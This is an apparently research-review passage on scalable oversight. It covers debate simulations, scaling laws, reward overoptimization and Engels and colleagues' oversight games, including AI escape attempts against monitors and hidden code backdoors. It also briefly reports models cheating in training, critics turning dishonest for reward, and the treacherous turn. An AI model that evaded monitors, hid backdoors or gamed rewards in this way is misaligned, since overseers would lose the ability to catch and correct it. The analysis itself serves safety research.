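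Kovařík and Carey also studied questions for which the error is sure to become small with enough arguments. In these questions, each fact can matter at most half as much as the one before it, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a fact. With 16 arguments per side, the error is at most 1/16 of the largest possible difference between answers, and with 100 it is at most 1/1,024. The researchers behind the synthetic approach hope to prove similar results for random graphs, but they warn that a result proved for one family of graphs might not hold for another. They consider choosing a realistic distribution the most important and hardest part of the method.

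Real data can mislead here. Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, is an obvious model for the mathematics graphs, but its editors leave out useless theorems and duplicate proofs. In a graph without useless theorems, rewarding agents for proving anything at all looks like a good rule. Records of real debates probably have a similar gap, since they leave out the arguments people rejected. The researchers suggest asking language models to list many good and bad claims about a question and estimate how the claims are connected. This should give a less selective sample, but it costs more and would build the models' biases about what counts as an argument into the test.

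They propose considering a simulation reliable if it ranks debate protocols in the same order as natural-language experiments on questions with known answers. A good simulation would have to match, for example, the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which whether debate outperformed a judge working alone depended on the judge and the type of task. It should also account for the finding by Elasky and colleagues that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference, whereas in the example above every extra argument shifts the verdict.

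Few rankings exist so far to compare a simulation's ranking with. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the existing experiments on debate don't generalize to other protocols. A simulation that ranked protocols at random would have a one in six chance of getting the order right for three protocols, and one in 120 for five. Even a convincing match would cover only problems small enough to have known answers. Two families of graphs could produce the same rankings on all of those problems and different rankings on larger ones.

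## What scaling laws can and cannot extrapolate

Researchers can simulate a debate of any size, but they can check the simulation only against experiments on small problems. Scaling laws are a more established way to extrapolate from small results to large systems. A scaling law is a formula that relates performance to model size, data, compute or general capability. Researchers fit it to a series of small models and use it to forecast how a larger one will perform.

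Such forecasts have worked very well for a language model's average prediction error, in one case at 300 times the compute of the training runs used to make the forecast. They are much less reliable for scores on particular tasks, such as a judge's accuracy in debates.

### The formula for language-model loss

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law:

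L(N) = (c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and c is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^-0.076, or 0.95, so each doubling cuts the loss by about 5%, whatever the model's size. On a graph with logarithmic axes the law is a straight line, which is easy to extend. The loss follows a similar law for compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

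A pure power law eventually predicts a loss of almost zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a form with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Researchers fit the law by training many models with different values of N and D, then choosing the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives Hoffmann and colleagues' values for A and α as about 406 and 0.34. With these values, increasing the model from one billion to ten billion parameters lowers the second term from 0.35 to 0.16.

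One explanation for the power law comes from simplified mathematical models of training, which *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) builds on. Suppose there is an endless list of patterns to learn, ordered by importance, and missing the nth pattern adds P/n^p to the loss. A model of size N learns the first N patterns. The rest add roughly a constant divided by N^(p-1) to the loss, which is a power law in N. On this account, the law extrapolates because a larger model learns patterns further down the same list. Loss is also an average over a huge number of predictions, so a sudden improvement on a few of them barely changes it.

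### How well the forecasts have worked

The two founding studies disagreed about how to use additional compute. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, a lab with 100 times more compute should train a model about 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about tenfold, and found that most large models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters the studies counted and how they tuned their small models.

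Forecasts of the loss itself have done better. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without partial results. Delphi, a series of 88 training runs by the Marin project, is a more open test. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the project's model card, Marin registered its forecast in advance and came within 0.2% of the final loss of its largest model (25 billion parameters). The method has also worked outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a scaling law for particle physics models predicted the loss of five held-out models to within 0.7%, at up to 113 times the compute of the runs used to fit it.

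But the formula alone does not guarantee this accuracy. *Meta Models* (2026) compared forecasts for Delphi's seven largest runs. Marin's own forecast was off by an average of 0.018 nats, the unit of loss, while a plain fit of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was off by 0.149. Li and Maddison tested the formula on Hoffmann and colleagues' original data. It matched the runs well when they fitted it to all of them. When they fitted it only to the lower-compute runs, leaving a 50-fold gap in compute, its predictions for the higher-compute runs were noticeably worse. A close fit to existing results is therefore weak evidence that a law can forecast new ones.

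Small models' results also depend heavily on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried different numbers of settings for models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With four or 16 settings per size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 they could see it imprecisely, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. This is discouraging for debate research, where experimenters often try only a few prompts or training setups. Elasky and colleagues found that a simpler prompt for the judge halved debate's benefit for one pair of models, so a trend across models could easily come from how well a prompt suited each one.

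Even with good tuning, when Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs, the fits gave similar predictions near the data but widely different estimates of the floor that loss would eventually reach. Statistical error bands can show this kind of uncertainty, and one in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) widens with distance from the fitted runs. But the band is calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct, so it does not account for the possibility that the true curve has a different shape.

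### Predicting play on larger boards

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied a setting closer to debate, a two-player game that models learn by playing against themselves. The game was Hex, in which players take turns placing tokens on a board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, which took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

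How often a player wins depends on the opponent, so Jones measured strength with Elo scores. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the standard formula for the probability that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B - R_A)/400))

A player has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with an equal rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 91% with a lead of 400. Only the difference matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Jones set it at perfect play, using a program called MoHex that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

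The best rating a model could reach followed a simple pattern:

Elo ≈ 510 × log₁₀(C) - 430 × b - 4,400

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and b is the width of the board. Doubling the compute raises a model's Elo rating by about 150 points, enough to beat the original model about 70% of the time. Each extra row and column lowers the rating by 430 points, so perfect play takes about seven times as much compute on the next larger board.

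Jones fit the law to small boards and accurately predicted results on larger ones, which is the most important result for oversight. The error shrank exponentially as Jones included more small boards in the fit. If debate behaved the same way, researchers could measure it on short arguments and forecast its performance on long ones.

Jones compares Hex to a lottery in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much compute as their opponent would win two thirds of the time, close to the measured rate. Perhaps more training gives a Hex player more strategies to choose from rather than sudden insights. Jones cautions that the smooth scaling could result from the game's simple rules, although *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar laws for the board games Connect Four and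 Pentago.

A scaling law for debate may be less clean than the one for Hex, for two reasons. First, Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule, and debate might too, if some tricks work only against certain opponents. Second, and more importantly, winning a debate matters only if the winner is right, whereas winning is the whole purpose of Hex. A debater's rating could rise because the debater argues better or because it has learned to fool the judge. Khan and colleagues dealt with this by giving each debater separate ratings for arguing right and wrong answers. Engels and colleagues have since built scaling laws for oversight on Elo scores.

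### Reward that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how a model comes to exploit an imperfect judge. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and a second model, the policy, is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Measuring the effect of this exploitation with people would have taken a very large number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as artificial ground truth. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from pairs of outputs that the gold model had labeled. The researchers then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored its outputs with the gold model.

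They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one the proxy likes best. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. The gold reward followed a different formula for each:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α - βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α - β log d)

R is the average gold reward, set to zero for the starting policy. The distance d measures how far optimization has moved the policy from its starting behavior, and is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The fitted constant α describes how much true improvement the proxy gives at first, and β describes how quickly exploiting the proxy's errors reduces that gain. Each method has its own α and β.

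In the best-of-n formula, reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β - 1). The table uses the best-of-n formula with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n - (n - 1)/n.

| Answers per question (n) | Distance (d) | Gold reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
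| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |

In this example, the reward only rises up to 1,000 answers, yet a correct formula fitted to those results would forecast the later fall. Gao and colleagues tested this kind of forecast by choosing their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then running an experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula held. This was a real advance prediction, but it was a shorter extrapolation than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d increased by only 30%.

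The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the peak reward for proxies of different sizes. Larger proxies had a smaller β, meaning they were harder to exploit. The amount of training data had a less regular effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) clarified this effect, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, more optimization brings no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy. Doubling a gain that is limited by data would mean raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

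A proxy has much the same role as a weak judge in debate training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, its accuracy also rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a scaling law fitted to such runs, researchers could estimate when to stop training and how much a critic or a better judge would delay the peak in accuracy.

### Smooth loss and abrupt scores

Even a perfect forecast of loss doesn't determine how well a model will do on a task. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets 90% of steps right completes the task 35% of the time, and one that gets 99% right completes it 90% of the time. Errors compound in the same way in recursive decomposition.

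| Accuracy per step | Ten-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically 0% |
| 80% | 11% | Practically 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

On a test of 200 ten-step tasks, the 50% model would probably solve none, and its score alone would give no sign of progress to come. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

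Other researchers replied that such jumps come from how experimenters score the task. This is true of the ten-step example, where the jump disappears if the experimenter scores each step. But some jumps remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models improve only after their loss falls below a threshold, even on continuous measures. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which models learned facts from invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. In that experiment, the loss itself changed sharply with model size.

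Researchers can sometimes recover a trend by making the task easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models varying amounts of help, such as part of a worked solution. Small models that scored near zero without help scored well above zero with it, and accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and model size. The team fitted one law to both variables, then set the help to zero to forecast unaided performance. Using Delphi models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute, they predicted that model's 25.9% score on school mathematics problems to within 3 points, while an ordinary scaling law missed by 13. Across all the models and tests they studied, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Debate researchers might try something similar with weak judges, by telling them roughly where in an argument the flaw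 is.

Studies disagree about how often task scores follow a usable trend without such help. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). Small changes in setup also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean law in one study but went up and down in another that used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. Krajewski et al. (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic and report that a law can describe task performance, but they tested its forecasts only up to 6.7 times the training budget, far short of the 300-fold forecasts for loss.

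### Trends that bend or reverse

Performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

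Other curves have a structural break, a point beyond which a different formula applies. Jones's Hex results contain two. With too little compute, a model plays no better than chance and extra training makes no visible difference. With more compute, its rating climbs steadily until it reaches perfect play and levels off. Results from the first flat part alone would not show how steep the climb is or where it begins. Gao and colleagues also left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because they were barely better than chance and did not fit the trend.

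Extrapolating scaling laws can sometimes show that one of them must fail. Kaplan and colleagues found that, far beyond their largest models, their compute law predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed. At least one law therefore had to break down before the two lines crossed, at roughly a trillion parameters. They could estimate this limit only because they had two laws to compare, and the estimate was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

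For oversight, the most worrying break in a scaling law would come from a change in how the supervised model behaves. Gao and colleagues warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They write that their laws may break down once models can do this, and advise caution in extrapolating. Irving's guess that debate works only above some level of judge ability also implies a break, and precise measurements on one side of it would not show what happens on the other.

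### What an oversight experiment needs before anyone can fit a law

Researchers need an outcome that they can compare with the truth. In debate this could be the share of correct verdicts on questions with known answers, but a debater's win rate is not enough. Where no answer key exists, researchers can use a gold model like Gao and colleagues', but the resulting law describes only agreement with that model. Gao and colleagues point out that it misses any gap between the labels and what people want. The outcome also needs room to improve, and the commercial models that judged Carro and colleagues' technology questions had little room.

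The experiment also needs a variable that researchers can change over a wide range while keeping other things the same. The proxies in Gao and colleagues' study all shared one architecture, and the largest had a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models from several companies, which differed in their training as well as their ability. A series of judges from one model family would be easier to interpret, as would a series of tasks with adjustable length, such as the permutation puzzles from the first amplification experiment. Those puzzles had six levels of splitting, though, which is a short range.

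Finally, researchers have to hold out some results to test the forecast, preferably those for the strongest models or longest problems. Lourie and colleagues fitted their small-scale laws on models of up to 34 million parameters, compared methods on models of 67 to 134 million, and kept a model of 268 million for the final test. The last two steps need separate models because researchers who try many formulas will usually find one that matches the validation results by chance. Khan and colleagues could have run a modest version of this test with their 20 debaters by fitting a law to the weaker ones and using it to predict judges' accuracy with the strongest.

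## Measured scaling laws for oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games between an overseer and an adversary, and fitted lines to how each side's skill changes with general capability. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseen system is 400 rating points more capable than its overseer. The estimates range from 9.4% to 51.7%. Debate has the highest estimate, but a judge who guesses would be right half the time.

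The method compares very different kinds of oversight on one scale, more directly than any earlier experiment on debate. The estimates are less convincing because they are all for a system stronger than any the experimenters tested.

### Two scores for every model

Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and the adversary the Houdini. In each game, every model plays both roles against every other model. The win rates give each model two Elo scores per game, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight. An overseer rated 400 points below its adversary wins about 9% of the time.

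They then plotted these scores against each model's general capability. They expected three phases:

1. Below some level of capability, g₁, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference.
2. Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, the score rises in a straight line.
3. Above g₂, the score is flat again because the model already plays as well as the game allows.

In the middle phase, the score is

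E(g) = E₁ + m × (g - g₁)

where g is general capability, E₁ is the score on the lower plateau and m is the slope. With a slope of 2, a model that gains 100 points of general capability gains 200 points in the game. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the real relationship may be curved and that they chose a straight line for simplicity.

For general capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. These ratings are also Elo scores, but they measure success in winning votes.

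### Why they started by counting to 21

Engels and colleagues first tried the model on Counting-to-21, a simple version of Nim that has nothing to do with oversight. Two players take turns counting upward by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each language model wrote a short program to play the game, and the programs competed.

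This game was a good first test because anyone can work out perfect play, so scores must have an upper plateau. All three phases appeared. The weakest models' programs were about equally bad, then scores rose with general capability, and they leveled off once models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models fit the pattern poorly, which Engels and colleagues attribute to Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflecting what people like.

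The test shows that the method can recover the expected shape when it is present, and that chat ratings are related to at least one skill other than chatting. But it provides little evidence about oversight. Both players in Counting-to-21 do the same job, unlike a judge and a debater, and neither has to persuade anyone. Programs with errors also lost automatically, so the lower plateau may partly reflect an inability to write working code. Most importantly, nobody knows where the plateaus are in debate, or whether a debater ever runs out of better ways to persuade a judge.

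### The debate game

The debate experiment followed the 2024 setup of Kenton and colleagues. The judge won by picking the right answer. The experiment used thirteen models, with Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1377 (a version of ChatGPT-4o). The others included Claude 3.5 Haiku and models from the Gemini, Gemma and Qwen families. All thirteen date from early 2025 or before.

The main results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Judges' scores rose with general capability, while debaters' scores stayed about constant. Engels and colleagues found similar results on QuALITY, the reading questions used in earlier debate experiments, and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both scores stayed mostly flat as general capability rose, so more capable judges had little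 or no advantage.

The debaters' line can be flat even if more capable models are better at lying, because the game treats both debaters together as the adversary and both come from the same model. A more capable model improves both the liar and the honest opponent, and the two improvements can cancel out. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, which in this game would appear as a falling line for the debaters. A flat line is less encouraging than that, but much better than a rising one.

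Engels and colleagues call the result promising because it suggests that a good judge might remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. That depends on the debaters continuing to oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The judges' line may also rise simply because more capable models know more of the answers before they read any debate. The Elo scores don't distinguish this knowledge from skill at judging arguments.

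The fit also relies on only 13 models, whose ratings are unevenly spread. Nine are within 119 points of one another and only three are above 1300, so the slope depends heavily on a few models at the ends. The team chose between a straight line and a line with a plateau using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalizes extra parameters. Using this criterion doesn't make the slope more certain.

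### The other three games

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent by discussion and voting. Both sides improved with general capability, but the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the adversary hides a flaw in a program and the overseer looks for it. The adversary improved much faster than the overseer. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens. The monitor improved with general capability, while the escaping system hardly improved.

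The Wargames result shows that a flat line can be hard to tell from a rising one. The paper describes the escaping system's score as mostly constant. The online summary by three of its authors, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes the score as rising, but with a much less clean fit than the monitor's score.

### What the slopes imply

The slopes determine what happens to oversight as both sides become more capable. Suppose the overseer and the adversary would have equal scores in a game if both had a general rating of 1200, but the adversary's general rating is always 200 points higher than the overseer's. The table shows how often the overseer wins for three invented pairs of slopes.

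| Overseer's rating | Adversary's rating | Both slopes 1 | Overseer 0.5, adversary 1 | Overseer 1, adversary 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 1400 | 24% | 24% | 36% |
| 1600 | 1800 | 24% | 9% | 64% |
| 2000 | 2200 | 24% | 3% | 85% |

If the slopes are equal, only the capability gap matters. If the adversary's slope is steeper, the same gap becomes more dangerous as models improve. In the fourth column, the overseer's deficit in the game grows from 200 to 400 to 600 points while the gap in general capability stays the same. With the slopes reversed, the overseer eventually wins most games against a more capable adversary.

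Unless the slopes are equal, a result for a "400-point gap" is therefore incomplete without the overseer's capability level. The result also depends on the starting scores. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight methods so that overseers start with an advantage and gain more from extra capability than adversaries do.

### Overseers that train their own successors

An overseer that can't oversee a much more capable system directly might be able to oversee it in stages. In nested oversight, people use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that works, they trust the stronger model too and use it to oversee the next. Iterated amplification has a similar loop.

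Engels and colleagues divide the capability gap into n equal steps and multiply the overseers' chances of winning at each step, because one failure is enough to ruin the whole process. More steps make each adversary easier to handle but create more chances to fail. When both slopes are 1, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D/n - L)/400))^n

D is the total capability gap, and L is the overseer's lead in the game over an adversary of equal general capability. The table applies the formula to a 400-point gap.

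| Overseer's lead at equal capability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 200 | 24% | 25% | 17% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Nesting lowers the overseer's chance of success when it has no lead, because it will probably lose the game at each step. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best in this case. When the overseer has a lead, nesting helps a little if the gap is 400 points and can help much more if the gap is larger. With a gap of 2,000 points and a lead of 1,500, the overseer succeeds about 5% of the time in one step and more than 99% of the time in 11 steps. When the game is very easy for the overseer, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of the gap.

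So nested oversight can extend a method that already favors the overseer, but it can't rescue one that doesn't.

The table shows what Engels and colleagues estimated for the four games, using the best number of steps for each.

| Game | How scores change with general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge's rises, the debaters' is nearly flat | 51.7% |
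| Mafia | Both rise, the villagers' faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both rise, the adversary's much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The monitor's rises, the adversary's is mostly flat | 9.4% |

Wargames has the lowest estimate even though its slopes favor the monitor, probably because the monitor starts so far behind. According to the online summary, success is almost zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, but in the paper Debate levels off near 50%.

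That difference comes from the rules of the games. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, but a player who moves at random in the other games almost never wins. An estimate of 51.7% therefore means the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. It can't be compared directly with 13.5% in Mafia, and it isn't evidence that debate is the safest of the four methods.

Nesting also helps little in Debate because the debaters' line is nearly flat. If it were perfectly flat, the first judge would face debaters as difficult as those the last judge faces, and every extra step would only add another chance to fail. The first judge's accuracy would then limit that of the whole process. The judges in the experiment were right in roughly 40% to 90% of debates, depending on the pairing, so a better first judge could make a large difference.

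### From a game to a failure rate

Engels and colleagues want this kind of calculation to produce failure rates like those used for other dangerous technologies. They cite US limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation for nuclear reactors. By the Elo formula, an overseer would need a 1,600-point lead to fail only once in 10,000 games. The team played 50 Wargames for each pair of models, far too few to detect such a rare failure.

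Engels and colleagues also point out that the risk depends on how often oversight has to succeed. If each round works 90% of the time and a single failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure falls below half after seven rounds. They suggest that, with more realistic games, the same method could estimate the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. The current games can't support that estimate, and the paper presents them only as a first step.

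### How far the lines reach

The Chatbot Arena ratings of the tested models span 274 points. A system 400 points above the weakest model would be 126 points above the strongest, and a system 400 points above the strongest would be much further outside the data. All the headline estimates therefore extrapolate at least one fitted line beyond the tested range.

In the Backdoor Code games that the models actually played, even the strongest adversaries did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers. The 10.0% estimate for the overseer comes from extending the adversary's steep line beyond those games. An error of 0.5 in the line's slope would change the adversary's predicted score by 200 points for every 400 points of extrapolation. With a 200-point error, an overseer expected to win 50% of its games could win anywhere from 24% to 76%.

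The adversary's slope also may mostly reflect skill at writing backdoors that work, rather than skill at hiding them. More capable models wrote more working backdoors, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection. Once nearly all backdoors work, the line should flatten unless models also become better at hiding them.

The estimates assume that skill does not plateau beyond the range of the data, although the theory includes plateaus. They are too pessimistic if the adversary's skill levels off first and too optimistic if the overseer's does. Much stronger models have appeared since 2025, so researchers could test the assumption directly by having them play the games and comparing their scores with the original trend lines.

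### Chat ratings and prompted liars

A model can win votes on Chatbot Arena with an agreeable style, so a higher rating doesn't always mean greater capability. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 411* on an audit that questioned how well the rankings track capability. Engels and colleagues consider the rankings reasonably reliable but imperfect.

Random errors in the ratings, which are on the horizontal axis, tend to make a fitted line flatter than the true one. This could partly explain the nearly flat lines in Debate and Wargames. If some companies tune their models for the rankings more than others, the errors are not random, and the slope could be wrong in either direction.

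The adversaries, too, were prompted rather than trained to evade oversight. Engels and colleagues say that this may understate what a truly adversarial model could do, but they couldn't fine-tune many of their models, which were proprietary. Companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames. A model's score as an adversary therefore depends on whether it agrees to play as well as on its ability. If companies train their more capable models more thoroughly against deception, the adversary's line will look flatter than it would for models that had learned to deceive. The training experiments on mathematics problems suggest that this matters, since critics there stopped behaving honestly once dishonesty earned more reward.

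A slope can even change sign depending on how models are prompted. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists one study in which the largest pretrained models were the least truthful and another in which larger models did better on TruthfulQA when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. TruthfulQA is also the main test in the debate game, so the judges' upward slope may reflect how companies had trained those models as much as it reflects capability.

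### Whether the steps are independent

Engels and colleagues calculated their estimates for nested oversight. They measured only single games and never used a model that had passed one stage to oversee the next.

Multiplying the chances of success assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If three independent steps each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed 51% of the time. If the steps always fail together, the figure is 80%, and if their failures never coincide, it is 40%. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could make errors better or worse. Models trained by similar methods may share blind spots, which would make failures coincide. That would raise the chance that every step succeeds, but it would also mean that when the first overseer misses a problem, the later ones probably miss it too.

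A more serious assumption is that winning a game makes the losing model trustworthy. In Backdoor Code, the overseer wins by catching one flaw in one program. That doesn't make the model that wrote the program a reliable overseer. Someone would still have to correct its behavior and confirm that the correction worked. In Debate, a correct verdict settles one question but doesn't change the debaters. Nested oversight needs a training step between games, which these experiments don't include. Engels and colleagues suggest testing the framework on RLHF and supervised fine-tuning, which would add that step.

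### Later work and amplification

Several 2026 papers build on the idea that oversight has its own scaling behavior. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* summarizes earlier work as showing that oversight success falls as the capability gap grows. The estimates generally fit this summary, but it omits large differences between games. In Debate, success can't fall much further once the judge is near chance.

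*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies scaling for a different method, which uses a lie detector to flag suspicious responses while training data is being labeled. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues' work on the capability gap but offers a procedure with formal guarantees for use while an AI agent is operating. Neither paper repeats the debate measurements. Repeating them would require the same games with newer models and a better measure of capability.

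The slopes also don't carry over to iterated amplification, despite its resemblance to nested oversight. None of the four games requires a model to split a question or combine the answers, and amplification has no adversary whose score could be compared with the overseer's. A comparable law would have to relate a model's capability to the accuracy of a team made up of a person and several copies of the model. The useful quantity would be the team's lead in accuracy over a single copy. If that lead shrank to zero at some level of capability, the model would have nothing more to learn from the team and the loop would stop improving it. Researchers would also have to vary the number of levels of splitting, because a team that leads on questions that need two levels might not lead on questions that need ten.

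## Choosing between small experiments, frontier models and theory

Engels and colleagues had to extrapolate their trends beyond every model they tested, and researchers disagree about how best to prepare for those more capable systems. Some want to work on the strongest available models, since those are closest to the future systems. Irving wants more small experiments and more theory, because he thinks even today's best models differ too much from superhuman ones.

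Experiments on strong models reveal problems that nobody predicted. Researchers can use a small experiment or a proof to study a predicted problem before any model is strong enough to show it.

### Practicing on models that know more than their users

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) starts with the example of GPT-3 giving medical advice. GPT-3 was trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could probably have advised a sick person better than strangers on Reddit could, but it tended to imitate a random internet user. Getting it to give the best advice it could, and knowing whether it had, is a small version of the problem of supervising a superhuman system. Cotra mainly argues that researchers should practice what they will eventually need to do well.

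Her projects use tasks with no simple scoring rule, such as giving advice or summarizing research. People try to train a model to do the task better than they could themselves, and ideally better than they could recognize without help. In one of her sandwiching examples, people who know only one of two languages train a translation model, and the researchers compare it with a model trained by bilingual people. The method also has to remain affordable if the model becomes 100 times larger.

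Cotra expected this work to carry over to stronger systems better than "gridworlds and games" would, because researchers who use large models have to deal with messy details. She thought the small settings would probably fall out of use as large models became easier to use. Debate researchers still use them, as the 2026 remake of the pixel game shows.

She conceded that her proposal did not directly address the treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well during training because it detects that it is in training, then becomes harmful later. She hoped that milder versions would appear first, in models too weak to do much damage.

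Dario Amodei, who coauthored the original papers on debate and amplification and now runs Anthropic, made a similar case in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said attempts at debate had stalled because a person can judge a debate only if the models argue coherently, which required models at or beyond the frontier. He also said that inventing a method was "a very small fraction of what needs to be done" and that most of the learning came from trying it and seeing what went wrong.

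*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example that would have been hard to predict from theory alone. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, as if it had taken on the character of a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help the researchers understand the environments.

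The history of debate research only partly supports the case for strong models. Debates between models became informative once the models were about as capable as GPT-4, but Barnes and Christiano discovered obfuscated arguments in experiments that used people instead of models.

### Why Irving expects a shift

In the August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described three ways of studying systems that don't exist yet:

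- Researchers can use the models closest to them, which is mainly what the large laboratories do.
- They can design a "scaledown," a small experiment that reproduces a specific obstacle they expect to meet on the way to superintelligence.
- They can write down a mathematical model of the future system and prove things about it.

He objects to relying on the first because he expects a sudden shift above human level, where people can no longer tell good work from bad and earlier results may not apply.

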